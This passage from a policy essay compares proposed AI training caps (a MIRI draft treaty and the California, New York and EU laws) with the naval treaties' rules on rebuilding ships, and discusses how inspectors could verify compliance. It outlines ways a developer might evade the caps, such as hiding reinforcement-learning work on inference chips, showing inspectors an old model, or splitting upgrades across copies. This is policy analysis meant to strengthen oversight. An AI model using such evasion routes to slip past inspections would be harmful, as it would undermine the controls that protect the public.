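Compute totals leave out a model's harness, much as the Washington treaty left out engines. A better harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games without further training, and the improvement would not have shown up in any of the totals.

California's law defines a frontier model as the trained model, so giving a model a new harness might not make it a "substantially modified version". A developer could reasonably decide either way in its framework. Harm from a model working with other software still counts as a catastrophic risk under the law if the model materially contributed to it.

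The MIRI draft leaves some doubt about whether its article on research covers work it does not list. The article restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, then lists training methods, chip design and chip manufacture. A much better harness might advance AI in that way, but it is not a training method and is not on the list. The word "includes" before the list favours the broader reading, in which the listed items are only examples. The Washington treaty's rebuilding clause had a similar problem and was less clear about which reading was right.

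The draft also assigns this question to a division of its technical body, which would interpret the categories and could change them. However, the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so a power that benefited from an unclear rule could block a clarification. The Washington treaty's amendment procedure had the same weakness.

#### Can a purpose test separate safety from capability?

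Exempting safety work from a training cap would encourage developers to argue as navies did when they justified new boilers and engines on defensive grounds. For example, developers train models on human preferences partly so that they refuse harmful requests, but the same training also makes the models much better at following instructions.

The MIRI draft would let its technical body approve exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities the body considers safe, in some cases above 10²⁴ FLOP. Reviewing work in advance is better than the naval system, in which each government judged its own work and waited to see whether anyone complained. But training that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful, so a reviewer who approves the training for its effect on obedience also approves a more useful model.

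A regulator could instead test the model before and after the training, and treat the work as safety work only if the model's dangerous abilities had not grown. This avoids arguments about motive, but further training can improve a model in one field and not in others, so a narrow set of tests could easily miss the ability that grew.

#### Reporting and exceptions

A duty to report work on old ships might have prevented the false 1922 story about British guns. The MIRI draft would require much more than the naval treaties did. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to report the training code, the data and the expected compute. The EU requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. After that, the provider records changes to the model in documentation that the authorities can request.

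The exceptions in the AI laws seem meant to spare small organisations the cost of compliance, whereas the naval exception for France and Italy let two weaker powers strengthen old ships in ways that the stronger ones could not. California and New York require full safety frameworks only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges. Europe relaxes some documentation duties for free, open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk.

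A company's size is a poor guide to the danger it poses when it can modify a powerful model that someone else trained. Size was a better guide for navies, because a smaller navy such as France's could not obtain a copy of a British capital ship such as HMS Hood.

The MIRI draft gives no country a larger allowance for training. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a smaller country would need the two leading powers' permission for even a moderate upgrade. The Washington treaty set lower limits for smaller navies but did not make them ask permission to rebuild a ship.

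### Could inspectors detect an upgrade?

A cap on upgrades requires some way to detect them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to confirm that the owner of a data centre is using its chips as declared, and rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

The paper describes six possible sources of evidence:

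- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think the three methods that depend on people could provide some assurance fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three need substantial research first, and until then a state could probably get around them.

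Their paper concerns rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and many upgrades are much smaller. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, 2,000 of these chips would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days and would reach the MIRI draft's limit for post-training in about 14 hours. A post-training run at that limit would use about 0.04 per cent of the monthly capacity of a data centre with 100,000 such chips. Inspectors who compared declared work with power readings would need extremely accurate figures to notice it, though a whistleblower could report a run of any size.

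Inspectors would also have to tell training apart from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does. With slow connections between chips, a company could therefore run its models but not train them on a large scale.

Reinforcement learning complicates this approach. A developer could generate and grade practice answers on chips approved for inference, where the work would look much like serving customers, then use the results to train the model on a smaller group of chips. Slow connections would still restrict the training step, but that step could be short.

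Improvements that use only inference would be even harder to check. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They do not consider this a serious problem with the models of August 2025, but they warn that the longer governments wait, the more an agreement would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more intrusive inspections.

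Testing models may be more promising than watching every chip. Baker and colleagues argue that much of verification consists of identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that inspectors can test them. If inspectors tested the same declared model every few months, a sharp rise in its scores would reveal an upgrade even if nobody had seen the training. The developer could still show them an old version and use a better one elsewhere, so the inspectors would also need to confirm which model was producing the data centre's output.

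### Where the comparison with battleships fails

The naval record is most useful for drafting AI rules. The terms "reconstructed" in 1922 and "substantially modified" in 2025 both determine whether a rule applies, but neither is defined, and the party doing the work is the first to interpret them. The record is less useful for predicting what developers would do under a cap, because models differ from ships in important ways.

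The Washington treaty listed 70 capital ships by name. Rebuilding one improved only that ship, and the navy had to pay again to improve the next. But a developer that improves a model can copy it to every data centre it owns at very little cost. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, other people can copy and modify them too.

Copying also makes a per-model allowance easier to evade. A developer could make ten copies of an old model, train each one on a different subject within its allowance, and send every question to the copy that handles it best. Users would see one much-improved product, although no copy had exceeded its allowance. A rule could count all versions descended from the same model together, but inspectors would have to know which models were related.

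Upgrading a model is also much faster than rebuilding a ship. The Warspite spent more than three years in the dockyard, visible to anyone who could see into Portsmouth harbour. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or about two days on 2,000 chips, and gave outsiders nothing to photograph. Annual reports, which the 1936 naval treaty introduced, would be far too slow for such changes.

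Undoing an upgrade is no more secure. Japan needed about three years to restore and modernise the Hiei, but a developer that agreed to withdraw an improved model could keep a copy and have it running again within hours.

When a company sells access to an AI model, outsiders can buy it and measure what the model can do. Naval attachés had no equivalent, because no foreign government could take the Warspite to sea and time her over a measured mile. But outsiders can test only the models on sale, and a developer may keep its best version for its own use.

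The agreements differ most in their purpose. The naval powers wanted to save money and keep a rough balance between their fleets. If every navy raised its guns by the same amount, the balance could survive, and the main loss was the cost of the work. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building an AI system dangerous enough to threaten everyone. If all developers improved their models equally, none would gain on the others, but all would be closer to the danger the agreement is meant to prevent.
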